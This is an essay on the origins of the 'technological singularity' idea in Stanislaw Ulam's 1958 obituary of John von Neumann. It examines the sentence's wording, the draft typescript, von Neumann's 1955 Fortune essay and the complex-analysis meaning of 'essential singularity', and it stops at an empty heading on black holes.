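# Von Neumann, Ulam and the idea of an approaching singularity in the 1950s

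## Von Neumann, Ulam and computing in the 1950s

The technological singularity is the idea that technical progress is speeding up towards a point past which human affairs cannot go on in their present form. Writers on the subject usually trace it to John von Neumann (1903–1957), a Hungarian-born American mathematician, because of one sentence in *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary by Stanislaw Ulam, a fellow mathematician who had been his friend for 25 years. In that sentence, Ulam recalls a conversation about ever faster technological progress and an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann had already published his own worries about technology in *Can We Survive Technology?*, which the American business magazine *Fortune* ran in June 1955. He argued that technology had outgrown both the size of the earth and the way people had divided it into states.

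Both texts come out of a small world of mathematicians who moved between university departments, weapons laboratories and the first electronic computers.

### The two men

Von Neumann grew up in Budapest, the eldest son of a banker. He wrote his first mathematical paper before he was eighteen, then earned a degree in chemical engineering in Zurich and a doctorate in mathematics in Budapest at about the same time. By 1927 he was a *Privatdozent*, a lecturer without a chair, in Berlin. In those years he worked on the axioms of set theory and the mathematical foundations of the new quantum mechanics.

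Ulam tells a story from this period that gives some idea of how von Neumann thought about the future. Most German lecturers of his rank expected to become professors before long, but von Neumann expected three appointments in the next three years for forty lecturers. He also thought that coming political events would make intellectual work very difficult. He accepted a visiting post at Princeton University in 1930, and in 1933 he became the youngest professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research institute in the same town.

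The public came to know von Neumann for computers, bombs and game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice, which he set out in a 1928 paper and then in a 1944 book with the economist Oskar Morgenstern). He seems to have ranked his work differently. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, Bochner (1958) reports that von Neumann once listed his essential work as quantum mechanics, the theory of operators, and a theorem about the long-run behaviour of dynamical systems, and did not include computing.

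Von Neumann came to computing because he had equations he could not solve. In the mid-1930s he took up turbulence and found that the usual methods failed on the equations for fluids in violent motion. No formula gives the solution, and often mathematicians lack even a rough picture of how it behaves. Late in 1943 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer asked him to visit Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico that was designing the atomic bomb, where he faced the same difficulty with more urgency. One plan for the bomb was implosion, which meant setting off explosives all around a ball of fissile material at the same moment to crush it. Even a crude mathematical model of the process led to equations that could not be solved explicitly, and solving them numerically with desk calculators would have taken far too long.

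Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School were then building the ENIAC, a fast electronic calculator that had to be rewired for each new problem. During 1944 and 1945 von Neumann worked out how a machine with fixed circuits could handle a very wide range of problems if its users supplied a coded list of instructions. His *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, circulated in June 1945, contains the first published logical design of a stored-program computer, one that keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data. Engineers still call this design the "von Neumann architecture", a contentious name because the report did not mention J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, who had led the Pennsylvania work. The IEEE Computer Society's *John Louis Von Neumann* stresses his role as a link between groups of scientists kept apart by wartime secrecy. Because he sat on several national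 committees, he could tell the people building the machines what Los Alamos needed. After the war he directed the construction of his own computer at Princeton, and had enormous calculations for Los Alamos under way before it was finished.

Ulam was born in 1909 in Lemberg, then in Austria-Hungary. The city became part of Poland after the First World War, as Lwów, and is now Lviv, Ukraine. He was a student there in 1927 when von Neumann, already famous, came for a congress. He first visited the United States at the end of 1935, at von Neumann's invitation. According to a short biography from the Linda Hall science library in Kansas City, he went to Los Alamos in 1943 on von Neumann's recommendation, and his skill with the motion of fluids was crucial to the implosion bomb. He and the physicist Edward Teller later came up with the design that made the hydrogen bomb practical.

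The two friends also developed the Monte Carlo method, which replaces an unmanageable calculation with a large number of random trials. To find the volume of an awkward shape inside a cube, for example, a machine picks random points in the cube and counts how many land inside the shape. The proportion that do approximates the shape's share of the cube's volume, and more points make a good approximation more likely. The method is impractical by hand but well suited to a machine that can do thousands of operations in the time a person takes to do one. Ulam therefore wrote the obituary both as von Neumann's friend and as a colleague who had worked with him while computing was changing.

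By 1954 von Neumann sat on many military and scientific committees. That October President Eisenhower named him to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran the American nuclear programme, and he dropped his other commitments except for chairing a committee on intercontinental missiles. The Senate approved the appointment in 1955, which is presumably why Ulam dates his membership from 1954 and Bochner from 1955. The essay was published in June 1955 with "Member, Atomic Energy Commission" under his name.

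That summer an x-ray showed the first signs of what turned out to be cancer. He went on working for some months. He was in a wheelchair when Eisenhower gave him the Medal of Freedom early in 1956. In April he entered Walter Reed Hospital in Washington, where he died on 8 February 1957, aged 53. His friends had noticed in 1954 that he looked very tired, but he wrote the essay before the diagnosis, so knowing that he was dying cannot explain its gloom.

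### How fast computing grew

At Los Alamos, von Neumann and Ulam had to work out whether a thermonuclear reaction, the fusion of light atomic nuclei, would spread through its fuel or die out. Answering this yes-or-no question took, by Ulam's count, more than a billion elementary arithmetical and logical operations. For many problems of this type, an answer accurate to about ten percent would have been enough, but the machine still had to carry out each intermediate step accurately because small errors can accumulate over a long calculation and swamp the result.

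After he and Ulam sketched such a calculation in one discussion, von Neumann guessed that it would probably take more steps of arithmetic than the human race had performed in its history. When they checked, they found that the world's schoolchildren did more multiplications in a few years than the calculation required.

If anything, the correction seems to favor the machine. If the calculation took a billion steps, a hundred million children each doing ten multiplications a day would match it in one day. Von Neumann, perhaps the fastest mental calculator of his generation, was wrong by a huge factor when he compared his own project with everything that had gone before. This small episode bears on any claim that the present has broken with the whole of the past, because such a claim needs an estimate of the past, which is easy to undercount. Still, the work at Los Alamos was new in that a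 few people could direct a billion steps at a single question, with later steps depending on earlier ones, while the children's sums were unrelated to one another.

Reliability had to grow along with speed, or long chains of operations would have been useless. In the essay, von Neumann described how the technology had developed by 1955, from the telephone relay through the vacuum tube to solid-state devices. Progress seemed to him to be accelerating with the last of these. Some aircraft carried a thousand tubes. The larger machines held up to 10,000 tubes and possibly more than 100,000 magnetic cores, and performed "many millions" of planned actions per second with only a few errors expected per day or week. If "many millions" is read cautiously as five million, a machine performed more than 400 billion actions a day, and about one in a hundred billion went wrong. He thought of automatic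 control as moving information around inside a machine or an organisation, and wrote that the sum total of progress in that sphere "is explosive".

To illustrate what "explosive" could mean in numbers, suppose that the capacity of computing machines had doubled every year from 1945. By 1955, after ten doublings, it would have reached 1,024 times its 1945 level. A slightly lower rate makes a large difference over ten years. If capacity had grown by 90 percent a year instead of 100, it would have reached only about 613 times its 1945 level.

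This is exponential growth, which means growth with a constant doubling time. If a quantity starts at C₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years it stands at

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/T).

In the tenth year of the example, capacity rises from 512 to 1,024, so that year adds as much as all earlier years had built up. Anyone working in computing at that pace could fairly have felt in 1955 that the last twelve months outweighed everything before them. The same would have been true in 1950, and it would be true again in 1960 if the doubling held. Because the feeling is accurate in every year, it is not evidence that a special year is close.

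Steady doubling also gives a finite result at every date. Doubling every year multiplies the starting amount by about a million after twenty years and about a billion after thirty, and the formula never breaks down. Such growth can outrun institutions, the supply of materials, or people's ability to keep up, but it contains no mathematical singularity. Either the singularity in the conversation Ulam remembered came from something other than steady doubling, or the word was a figure of speech.

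Ulam expected the machines to improve quickly. In the same obituary, he writes about von Neumann's project to forecast the weather by computer and notes that a full three-dimensional treatment of the atmosphere was impractical even on the most advanced machines. He adds in brackets that this might no longer be true, "say five years from now". If the machines doubled in power every year, they would improve by a factor of 32 in that time.

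*Moore's law*, the best-known doubling in computing, came later and concerns something narrower, the number of components on an integrated circuit. In a 1965 paper, Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, described this number as doubling every year. In 1975 he lengthened the forecast doubling time to two years. These estimates depend heavily on the doubling time chosen. Over a decade, Moore's change cuts the growth factor from 1,024 to 32.

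### *Fortune* and the year 1980

*Fortune* commissioned the essay in 1955 for "The Fabulous Future: America in 1980", a series in which prominent people described the next 25 years of American progress. In *Americans to Celebrate*, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg (2025) names among the contributors the Democratic presidential candidate Adlai Stevenson, Chief Justice Earl Warren and George Meany, the head of the country's main union federation. Ellenberg finds some quibbles in the series about conformity, world communism and the softening of American manhood, but on the whole the contributors other than von Neumann thought the future would be splendid.

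The commission also explains why the essay returns several times to 1980. The magazine had set that year as the horizon for everyone in the series, though a reader who comes to the essay from later writing on the singularity could easily mistake it for a prediction. Von Neumann expected the crisis he described to develop "far beyond all earlier patterns" between 1955 and 1980, but he wrote that nobody could say when or how it would end.

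*Fortune*'s editors evidently felt that their readers needed some preparation. In their note on von Neumann, they wrote that he shared with many scientists of the atomic age "a streak of the blues", though his was a delicate shade that "may be called constructive pessimism". The first of his creations they mentioned was the MANIAC, a computer they credited with a key role in building the hydrogen bomb and with a new understanding of the weather that might one day help people to control the climate.

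## What Ulam wrote in 1958

The remark is one sentence on the fifth page of Ulam's *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), an obituary he wrote for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. The obituary is 49 pages long with its appendices, and most of it covers set theory, operators, fluid flow and computing. The opening pages are more personal, and Ulam mentions the conversation about technology there, among recollections of von Neumann's love of gossip, his manner on committees and his jokes.

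### The sentence

Ulam opens with "One conversation centered on", which commits him to less than readers tend to assume. He does not name the other speaker, although he was presumably there himself, and he does not separate von Neumann's remarks from anyone else's. Two people can center a conversation on an idea that one of them doubts, or that both are only trying out, so Ulam's wording shows that von Neumann discussed the idea but not what he thought of it.

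Ulam doesn't give a date or place for the conversation either. It could have happened at any point in their friendship, from the early 1930s until von Neumann's last illness. The subject suggests the decade after Hiroshima, but only the publication of the remark can be firmly dated to the 1950s.

The topic was the "ever accelerating progress of technology" together with "changes in the mode of human life". "Ever accelerating" could describe the changes in life as well as the technology, and Ulam continues with "which gives", where two subjects would normally take "give". He seems to have had one process in mind, in which technology speeds up and ways of living change with it, but he doesn't quantify the speed.

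Ulam wrote that this process "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity". He may have meant that the appearance could be deceptive, or he may have used the phrase as a slightly formal way of writing "seems". Steady doubling, for example, can make any year look like a turning point when no special point lies ahead. The word "some" is also vague. "Essential singularity" is a technical term from complex analysis for an isolated point near which a function neither settles to a value nor goes steadily to infinity. Ulam did not explain the term, since he was writing for mathematicians.

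The singularity lies "in the history of the race", meaning the human race, and beyond it "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Without the words "as we know them", Ulam would be reporting talk of the end of human affairs, perhaps of extinction. His full sentence leaves open that they might go on in a form nobody in the 1950s would have recognised, and it doesn't indicate whether that form would be better or worse. People still debate whether the change was meant to be good or bad, as Ananyo Bhattacharya notes in *The real life and times of the scientist who inspired Dr Strangelove*, a Literary Hub extract from his 2022 biography of von Neumann.

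"Could not" is strong, however. Ulam hedges about whether the singularity is really approaching, but he does not hedge about what it would do.

### The worry about abstract science

The paragraph that contains the remark starts with a different subject. Ulam writes that von Neumann knew how far mathematicians judge their work on aesthetic grounds, and that he once said he feared civilisation might come to value abstract science less. Ulam quotes him as saying that "the interests of humanity may change", and that people might lose their curiosity about science and turn to "entirely different things". The remark follows and ends the paragraph.

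Ulam presents the two sentences as separate memories, writing that von Neumann "once expressed" the fear and that "one conversation" was about technology. He does not connect them, but the conversation about technology can be read as giving a cause for the fear. If human affairs cannot continue in their familiar form, pure mathematics is one of the affairs at risk, and a rapid change in how people live would be a good reason for their interests to change.

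One gloomy recollection may also simply have reminded Ulam of another. These pages are loosely organized. Within a few paragraphs he goes from the age at which mathematical powers decline (von Neumann first put it at about 26, and raised it as he got older) to opinions of colleagues to committee work, and right after the remark he turns to von Neumann's sense of humour.

The explanatory reading seems somewhat more likely, mainly because of a passage much later in the obituary. On page 39, Ulam reports that von Neumann expected a technological revolution to change human society profoundly, "in particular in the development of science". So von Neumann connected new technology with the future of science, though he may not have done so in this conversation.

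If the remark does explain the worry, von Neumann feared that people would stop caring about abstract science. That is an odd picture of what follows the singularity, because such a change in taste could happen even if no machine ever proved a theorem.

### From draft to print

The archives of the Institute for Advanced Study hold a typescript of an earlier version of the text, along with the letters that Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) exchanged about it. Ulam wrote to Oppenheimer, the Institute's director, on 30 December 1957, nearly eleven months after von Neumann's death. He called the enclosed article a "tentative and preliminary first draft", explained that he had to write it quickly to meet a deadline at the *Bulletin*, and asked what to omit or add. Oppenheimer replied on 9 January 1958 that he liked the alternation between the intimate and the formal and would not change a word.

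According to a note in the printed version, the editors received the paper on 8 February 1958, the first anniversary of von Neumann's death. They may well have had an earlier version, given the deadline Ulam mentioned in December.

The remark is on page 8 of the typescript, and both it and the quotation before it are worded as they are in print. Ulam revised the text around them. In the paragraph before, he changed "divination" to "intuition" in describing the powers of the mathematicians von Neumann admired. Two paragraphs after the remark, he added a story about a trip past Civil War battlefields, during which von Neumann showed that he knew the smallest details of the fighting. He also moved a sentence about the mathematicians Erhard Schmidt and Hermann Weyl from one paragraph to another. He left the worry about science and the remark side by side, which is weak evidence that he thought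 they belonged together.

The typescript shows that no editor added or reworded the remark. It also shows that Ulam wrote the published sentence quickly and never polished it, so it would be unwise to read much into details of wording such as "which gives". Oppenheimer's approval is not evidence that the sentence is accurate. He had known von Neumann well and raised no objection, but his reply is a few lines of general praise, and he may not have thought about the sentence at all.

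### Whose words

Ulam usually put quotation marks around phrases he remembered from von Neumann. He did so for the guess about the number of arithmetical steps in the thermonuclear calculation, and for a joke at Los Alamos about modern mathematics turning out to have applications after all. Even these quotations come from memory, but they show that he distinguished between repeating his friend's words and describing his thoughts. The remark about the singularity has no quotation marks, though the sentence just before it does, so Ulam was evidently not offering it as von Neumann's wording.

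There is a decent case that Ulam, not von Neumann, thought of calling it a singularity. On the next page he writes that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his view of the future "by inducing a sort of analytic continuation". Like "singularity", this is a term from complex analysis. It means extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined, in the only way its known values allow. The wording is plainly Ulam's own, and he revised it from "analytic prolongation" in the typescript. So he could compare history to a function without von Neumann's help. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Adventures of a Mathematician*, a profile of Ulam that shares its title with his memoir, describes his gift for following a scientific concept quietly and then giving it "an unexpected flip", like the end of a joke.

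But von Neumann had the same habit. In the paragraph after the remark, Ulam recalls that von Neumann made "often ironical" comments on "historical or social phenomena with a mathematician's formulation". In *New Light on von Neumann* (2009), the historian of economics Robert Leonard gives an example from Ulam's memoir, a line in von Neumann's banter about Jews and non-Jews that began "The goys have the following theorem". Describing the course of history as a function with an essential singularity would have fit this style, and he may have been half joking.

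There is better evidence that von Neumann held the idea of an approaching singularity than that he used the term. In the essay, he wrote that the growing scale of technological operations had a natural limit in the size of the earth, and that this limit was "now being reached, or at least closely approached". He therefore described, in print and under his own name, a process that speeds up and nears a point where it must change its character, though in that passage he called the point a limit.

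It is reasonable to credit von Neumann with taking part in the conversation and taking the subject seriously, and Ulam with the sentence. The obituary doesn't show which of them said "essential singularity", or whose caution "gives the appearance" reflects. Later writers have often been less careful. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who made the Singularity famous, wrote in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that Ulam "paraphrased" von Neumann, which is fair, if a little generous. Bhattacharya credits von Neumann with coining the term. Smith, in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, corrects an article that presented the sentence as von Neumann's own words from 1958, when he was already dead.

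### The search for a second account

Ulam wrote and spoke about his friend von Neumann several more times. *Perspectives in American History* (1969) includes an article he wrote with Harold Kuhn, Albert Tucker and Claude Shannon, under the same title as the obituary. In June 1976 he gave a lecture on von Neumann (Ulam 1976), and a catalogue summary lists its subjects as mathematical physics, quantum theory and hydrodynamics. His memoir was published the same year. Early in a later edition, *Adventures of a Mathematician* (1991), he explains that he had once undertaken a book on von Neumann's scientific life, and he marvels that a few scribbles on a blackboard "could change the course of human affairs".

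This last phrase is close to the wording of the remark, which adds a little to the case that the language was Ulam's. But it does not describe the conversation. Ulam was thinking of how pure mathematicians and theoretical physicists had changed the world, and he wrote nothing there about acceleration. A retelling by Ulam might add a date or a detail, but it would come from the same memory as the obituary, so it could not independently confirm that the conversation went as he reported.

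Confirming Ulam's account would require a letter of von Neumann's or testimony from somebody else who was present. Leonard used von Neumann's papers at the Library of Congress and the Institute for Advanced Study, and Ulam's at the American Philosophical Society. The papers of von Neumann's second wife, Klari, including her unfinished autobiography, were with his daughter Marina. Vinge, Bhattacharya and Smith all rely on the sentence in the obituary and offer no other witness. Unless another witness is found, the only evidence for the conversation is Ulam's hurried recollection.

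One of the letters that Leonard quotes shows von Neumann thinking about a break in history. In the summer of 1949, after abandoning Klari on a European holiday, he wrote to her to explain that every familiar corner of the continent reminded him of "a world which is gone". He described the rise of Nazism, and the way people reacted to it between 1933 and September 1938, as the greatest emotional shock of his life. He had already seen human affairs, as he knew them, fail to continue, but the cause was political and the break was in the past, so the letter is better evidence of his state of mind than of what he and Ulam discussed.

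### Which technology he had in mind

The remark refers only to "technology". The best evidence that von Neumann had a specific technology in mind is again on page 39 of the obituary, where Ulam reports that he "strongly believed" that the revolution begun by the release of nuclear energy would change human society more profoundly than "any technological discovery made in the previous history of the race". This is much firmer than the remark, because Ulam states it as von Neumann's belief and names the technology. Ulam also repeats the phrase "history of the race", which suggests that he connected the two passages, although he may just have liked the phrase.

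Ulam adds that von Neumann rarely talked about his lucky guesses ("successful guesses" in the typescript), but that he once mentioned one. As a very young man, he had believed that nuclear energy would become available in his lifetime and "change the order of human activities". If the story is right, von Neumann had connected nuclear energy with a transformation of human life well before anyone discovered fission.

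Bhattacharya records a darker version of the thought from shortly after Hiroshima, when von Neumann suggested, semi-seriously, that supernovae were advanced civilisations that had failed to solve the problem of living together but had "at least succeeded in achieving togetherness by cosmic suicide". He was clearly willing to talk about nuclear weapons as a possible end point of history.

There is also some evidence for computers. According to The Economist's *John von Neumann, not the coldest of cold warriors* (2021), an exhausted von Neumann told Klari in 1945 that the energy source he was helping to develop would make scientists both the most hated and the most wanted citizens of any country. He added that the computer would one day matter even more and might be even more dangerous. In Konstantin Kakaes's account of what must be the same night, von Neumann woke up and spoke of creating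 a "monster" that would change history, "provided there is any history left", and Klari said that the computers scared him most.

If the story is accurate, it is serious counterevidence to the passage on nuclear energy, because in it von Neumann compares the two technologies and chooses the computer. But it depends on Klari's memory of one night. She worked on her autobiography between his death in 1957 and her own in 1963. If the story comes from there, she wrote it down at least twelve years after the event, when computers had become far more important than they were in 1945. Ulam's memory could have been distorted in the same way, but his account has an advantage because he wrote about nuclear energy and the singularity in the same document and described the first as a settled belief.

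In the obituary, Ulam does not connect computing with the singularity, although he had several chances to. He ranks the theory of automata, a general theory of machines and organisms that process information, among von Neumann's most fertile ideas. He expects it to help mathematicians describe how the nervous system works, at first in a very simplified way, but he does not suggest that machines might come to outthink people. After discussing von Neumann's plans for predicting the weather, he turns to controlling the climate and cites the essay for the idea that nuclear energy could alter the circulation of the whole atmosphere. So he knew the essay when he wrote the obituary, but he did not mention it beside the remark about the singularity.

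Nuclear energy is therefore the most likely single answer, followed by computing. But there may not be a single answer. The two technologies developed together at Los Alamos, because von Neumann needed fast machines to design bombs, and the remark is about the acceleration of technology in general.

### Von Neumann as a forecaster

On the page after the remark, Ulam assessed his friend's past predictions. He wrote that he could testify that most of von Neumann's guesses about the political events leading to the Second World War and the military events during it "were amazingly correct". After the war, von Neumann became convinced that another calamity was extremely likely and would come almost immediately, a forecast that Ulam wrote "proved fortunately wrong".

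Ulam does not name the calamity, but he probably meant a third world war. Bhattacharya writes that von Neumann feared such a war so much that he supported a pre-emptive strike on the Soviet Union. Von Neumann later changed his mind.

Ulam thought that von Neumann had perhaps taken "a too exclusively rational point of view" of historical events, possibly because of "an over-formalized game theory approach". Game theory is used to find each player's best strategy, assuming that the others also play well. A forecaster who expects governments to behave like this may conclude that one will soon strike first if doing so is to its advantage, and so give too little weight to hesitation, habit and luck. Ulam was guessing that von Neumann reasoned this way. One failed forecast does not prove that von Neumann was unreasonable, since a war can be likely and still not happen.

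Von Neumann's successes as a forecaster are also hard to assess. Ulam does not list the guesses, state when von Neumann made them or count the failures, and friends tend to remember the predictions that came true. Ulam does report that von Neumann was good at predicting events a few years ahead in Europe, where he had grown up and whose history he knew in extraordinary detail. That record gives little reason to trust him about a break in the whole of human history, which is a different kind of forecast.

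If the conversation took place in the late 1940s, when von Neumann thought a catastrophe was close, the singularity they discussed might have been the war he was expecting, though Ulam treats the two separately. Ulam noted in 1958 that the calamity had not arrived when von Neumann expected it, but he did not say that von Neumann had been wrong about the singularity.

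## What "essential singularity" means in mathematics and could mean of history

Judging whether events have borne out the remark requires deciding what kind of event "some essential singularity" would be. In complex analysis, the term means something stranger than "a point where something becomes infinite".

### Three kinds of singularity

Complex analysis deals with functions of complex numbers, which have the form x + iy, where x and y are real numbers and i is the square root of −1. Each complex number can be pictured as the point on a plane with coordinates x and y. A function f assigns to each point z a complex number f(z). Analysts mostly study *analytic* functions, which exactly equal a series of powers around each point. A singularity is a point where this fails, often because the formula has no value there. It is isolated if the function is analytic everywhere else in some small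 disc around it. Every isolated singularity is removable, a pole or essential.

The function sin z / z has a removable singularity at zero. The formula gives the undefined expression 0/0 there, but at z = 0.1 the value is about 0.9983 and at z = 0.01 it is about 0.99998. The values approach 1 from every direction, so defining the function to be 1 at zero removes the singularity.

The function 1/z has a pole at zero. Its size is 100 at a distance of 0.01 from zero and 1,000 at a distance of 0.001, whatever the direction of approach. The growth is regular, and multiplying the function by z removes the pole.

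At an essential singularity the function has no limit, finite or infinite, as Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Essential singular point* defines it. The standard example is exp(1/z), the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power 1/z, and its behaviour near zero depends on the direction of approach:

- From the right, along the positive real numbers, it explodes. At z = 0.1 it is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and at z = 0.01 it is e¹⁰⁰, about 2.7 × 10⁴³.
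- From the left, it vanishes. At z = −0.1 it is about 0.000045, and at z = −0.01 it is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.
- Along the imaginary axis, where z = iy, it equals cos(1/y) − i sin(1/y). Its size is always exactly 1, but it circles the origin faster and faster. Between y = 0.1 and y = 0.01 it goes round about 14 times, and between 0.01 and 0.001 about 143 times.

No multiplication by a power of z can repair this. The reason is visible when the function is written as a series,

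exp(1/z) = 1 + 1/z + 1/(2z²) + 1/(6z³) + …

A pole has only finitely many terms with z in the denominator, so multiplying by a high enough power of z clears all the denominators. Here there are infinitely many such terms, which is how Lee defines an essential singularity in *Complex Analysis Notes*.

### The two theorems

Two theorems describe how a function behaves near an essential singularity. The Casorati–Weierstrass theorem states that in any disc around the singularity, however small, the function comes as close as you like to every complex number. To prove it, suppose that in some disc the function f stayed at least a fixed distance away from a number w. Then 1/(f − w) would be bounded near the point, so its own singularity there would be removable. That would mean f had at worst a pole, which contradicts the assumption that its singularity is essential.

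Picard's theorem is stronger. In every such disc, the function takes every complex value infinitely often, with at most one exception. For example, exp(1/z) equals 5 whenever z = 1/(ln 5 + 2πik), where k is any integer. The distance of these solutions from zero is about 0.62 for k = 0, 0.15 for k = 1 and 0.0016 for k = 100, and it keeps shrinking towards zero as k grows, so every disc around zero contains infinitely many of them. The exceptional value is 0, which exp(1/z) never equals.

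### Analytic continuation

Ulam's other term from complex analysis, "analytic continuation", is easiest to understand from the series 1 + z + z² + z³ + …. This has a finite sum only when the absolute value of z is less than 1. At z = 0.5, for example, it adds up to 2. Wherever the sum is finite, it equals 1/(1 − z), and that formula is defined everywhere except at z = 1. At z = 2 the series is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + …, which has no finite sum, but the formula gives −1. Analytic continuation means extending the function in this way, beyond the region where the series defines it.

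If two analytic functions agree along any stretch, however short, they agree wherever both can be continued along the same path. Ordinary extrapolation lacks this uniqueness, since any number of smooth curves can pass through the same past data and then separate. Ulam therefore needed the hedge when he wrote that historical knowledge gave von Neumann "a sort of" analytic continuation.

A singularity is a point to which a function cannot be continued. *Isolated singular point*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, calls a singularity isolated if the function can be continued along every path that stays close to the point and avoids it, but along no path to the point itself. An isolated singularity therefore blocks the direct route, but we can still find the function's values on the other side by going around it. For example, someone who knows 1/(1 − z) only near z = 0.5 can go around z = 1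 through the complex plane and find the value at z = 2. The same method works for an essential singularity.

Mathematicians use the term *natural boundary* for a curve that a function cannot be extended across at any point. For example, the series z + z² + z⁴ + z⁸ + …, in which the powers keep doubling, defines a function inside the circle of radius 1 that cannot be extended across the circle anywhere. This term fits Ulam's wording, "beyond which" something "could not continue", more closely than "essential singularity" does.

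### Infinity at a date

In one common reading, the singularity is a moment when some quantity becomes infinite. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name to the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually because it has "shot off toward infinity", and treats the rate of progress as that function.

The words "ever accelerating progress" fit this reading, but not much else in the sentence does. Ulam names no quantity and no date. He also doesn't mention anything like hyperbolic growth, whose formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The reading needs growth of that kind, because a quantity that doubles steadily stays finite at every date. "Essential singularity" would also be the wrong term, because a simple climb to infinity is a pole.

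Ulam and von Neumann could evidently discuss accelerating growth, and even be alarmed by it, without invoking a singularity. Fifteen pages after the remark, Ulam writes that von Neumann worried about mathematics failing to keep up with the "exponential increase" of problems and ideas in the physical sciences. In one conversation Ulam suggested that "a sort of Malthusian divergence" might take place. Thomas Malthus had argued that population multiplies while the food supply only grows by addition. In Ulam's version, science and technology would grow in a geometrical ratio and mathematics in an arithmetical one. If both start at 1, and one doubles at each step while the other adds 1, they reach 1,024 and 11 after ten steps. Von Neumann agreed that this might happen, though both men ended up hoping that mathematics would keep "conceptual control" of the exact sciences for a long time.

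There is also a physical objection. One contributor to *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a set of responses that the economist Robin Hanson collected, writes that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". In other words, real processes meet friction, and a formula that reaches infinity has usually left it out.

Von Neumann knew this from his wartime study of shocks, the sudden jumps in pressure and density that form in a fast-moving gas. If the equations leave out viscosity, the internal friction of the gas, a smooth flow can steepen until its slope becomes infinite and the ordinary equations stop applying. He and the physicist Robert Richtmyer added an artificial viscosity, which spread each jump over a short distance so that a computer could calculate step by step through the shock. Having removed a singularity himself by adding a resistive term,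 von Neumann would hardly have taken an infinite value in a formula as a prediction about the world.

The infinity reading is defensible only if the infinity is taken as a sign that the formula is no longer valid. A commenter defended the idea on roughly these grounds under Backreaction's *What is a singularity?* (2014), a blog post by the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder. Hossenfelder replied that if a theory of technological progress diverges, "it just means you've left its regime of applicability". I think she is right, and if so, the infinity reading becomes a claim about the limits of prediction.

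### The limit of extrapolation

On another reading, the singularity is the point past which nobody can predict the future from the past. Vinge described his Singularity as a point "where our old models must be discarded", and quoted Ulam's sentence as an early mention of it. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he took von Neumann to mean that progress would make the situation "unknowable".

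The best evidence for this reading is the phrase on Ulam's next page. If a forecaster extends history as an analyst extends a function, the method stops working at a singularity. Ulam's change from "prolongation" to "continuation" adds a little support. It replaced what looks like a carry-over from the French *prolongement analytique* with the standard English term, so he was using the language of complex analysis with some care within a page of the remark. But the phrase describes how von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts in general, and Ulam does not link it to the singularity.

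Hossenfelder also thinks that von Neumann meant a breakdown of predictability, and in Backreaction she supports this with the function exp(−1/x). She says that as x shrinks to zero, the function and all its derivatives (its slope, the rate at which the slope changes, and so on) go to zero, so no power series around that point can recover it. This is true only when x approaches zero from the right, since from the left the function grows without bound. Her example works well if the function is set to zero for all negative x. The curve is then flat until x = 0 and rises smoothly afterwards, and no measurement of the flat part, however precise, could reveal that a rise was coming.

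That is a good model of an unpredictable event, but it doesn't fit Ulam's sentence well, because the process he describes "gives the appearance of approaching" the singularity and a flat line does not. If the remark is about prediction, it must concern an event that people can see coming but whose consequences they can't foresee.

### The end of the present way of life

The last clause of the remark can also be read literally, to mean that human affairs "as we know them" could not continue and the present way of life would end. This reading requires no mathematics. It fits the wording best, because Ulam writes about what would happen to human affairs, not about what anyone could know, and it also fits the earlier mention of changes in "the mode of human life".

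Poundstone (2019), in *The doomsday calculation*, combines this with the reading about prediction. He calls the singularity in Ulam and von Neumann's sense "the ultimate black swan event" (a black swan is a rare and momentous event that nobody expected) and adds that it "could be another name for doomsday". His book is about attempts to estimate how long humanity will last, which may be why he associates the remark with extinction.

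Poundstone quotes Ulam as writing "beyond which human affairs…could not continue", omitting the crucial words "as we know them". Doomsday is one way human affairs as we know them could end, so Poundstone's "could be" is defensible, but the full sentence doesn't favour doomsday over a transformation. The "black swan" has the same difficulty as the flat curve, since it is odd to describe an event as both unforeseeable and visibly approaching.

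Elsewhere in the book, Poundstone describes a singularity as "a boundary of the reference class" and the end of the world "as we know it". A reference class is the group of observers that a person making such an estimate belongs to. It could end without anyone dying, if people's descendants became too different to count as members. This is much closer to what Ulam wrote.

The readings about prediction and about the way of life are compatible. If the present way of life ended, forecasts that assumed it would continue would be wrong. But unpredictability does not imply that a way of life is ending, since the weather a month ahead is also unpredictable. Ulam wrote that human affairs would change beyond recognition, and his choice of a mathematical term suggests that extrapolation would fail as a result.

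### How far to trust the mathematics

All this assumes that Ulam meant "essential" in its technical sense. He could have meant simply "fundamental", and "singularity" could mean little more than a unique event. Hossenfelder rejects the idea that the adjective is filler, and she is probably right. "Essential singularity" is a fixed expression, and a mathematician writing for mathematicians would have recognized the technical sense even if he also liked the everyday one. Still, Ulam wrote in haste and may have picked the phrase because it sounded serious.

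A more serious problem is that time is a real variable. The theorems of Casorati–Weierstrass and Picard concern a whole disc in the complex plane, while history approaches any date along a line, from one side only. If t is time and the singularity is at t = 0, then exp(1/t) falls towards zero as the date approaches, while exp(−1/t) grows without bound, though both have essential singularities there. Wolfram's *Visualize Essential Singularities* plots a function that oscillates ever faster near zero but seems to settle to zero along the real axis. Only its values elsewhere in the plane reveal the essential singularity.

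Nothing in the remark supports reading the theorems as a picture of history in which every outcome, from paradise to extinction, becomes possible just before the end. A forecaster also cannot use the detour around a singularity, because the detour runs through the complex plane and dates are real numbers.

A metaphor also doesn't have to be exact. Ulam writes that von Neumann's mathematical comments on society often had the humour of a statement "true only in the vacuous set", meaning one that is true only because it applies to nothing. A theorem about the singularities of history would be one such statement. We can use the technical meaning to rule out a simple climb to infinity as the obvious sense of the phrase, but not to work out what the two men expected to happen.

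### Black holes

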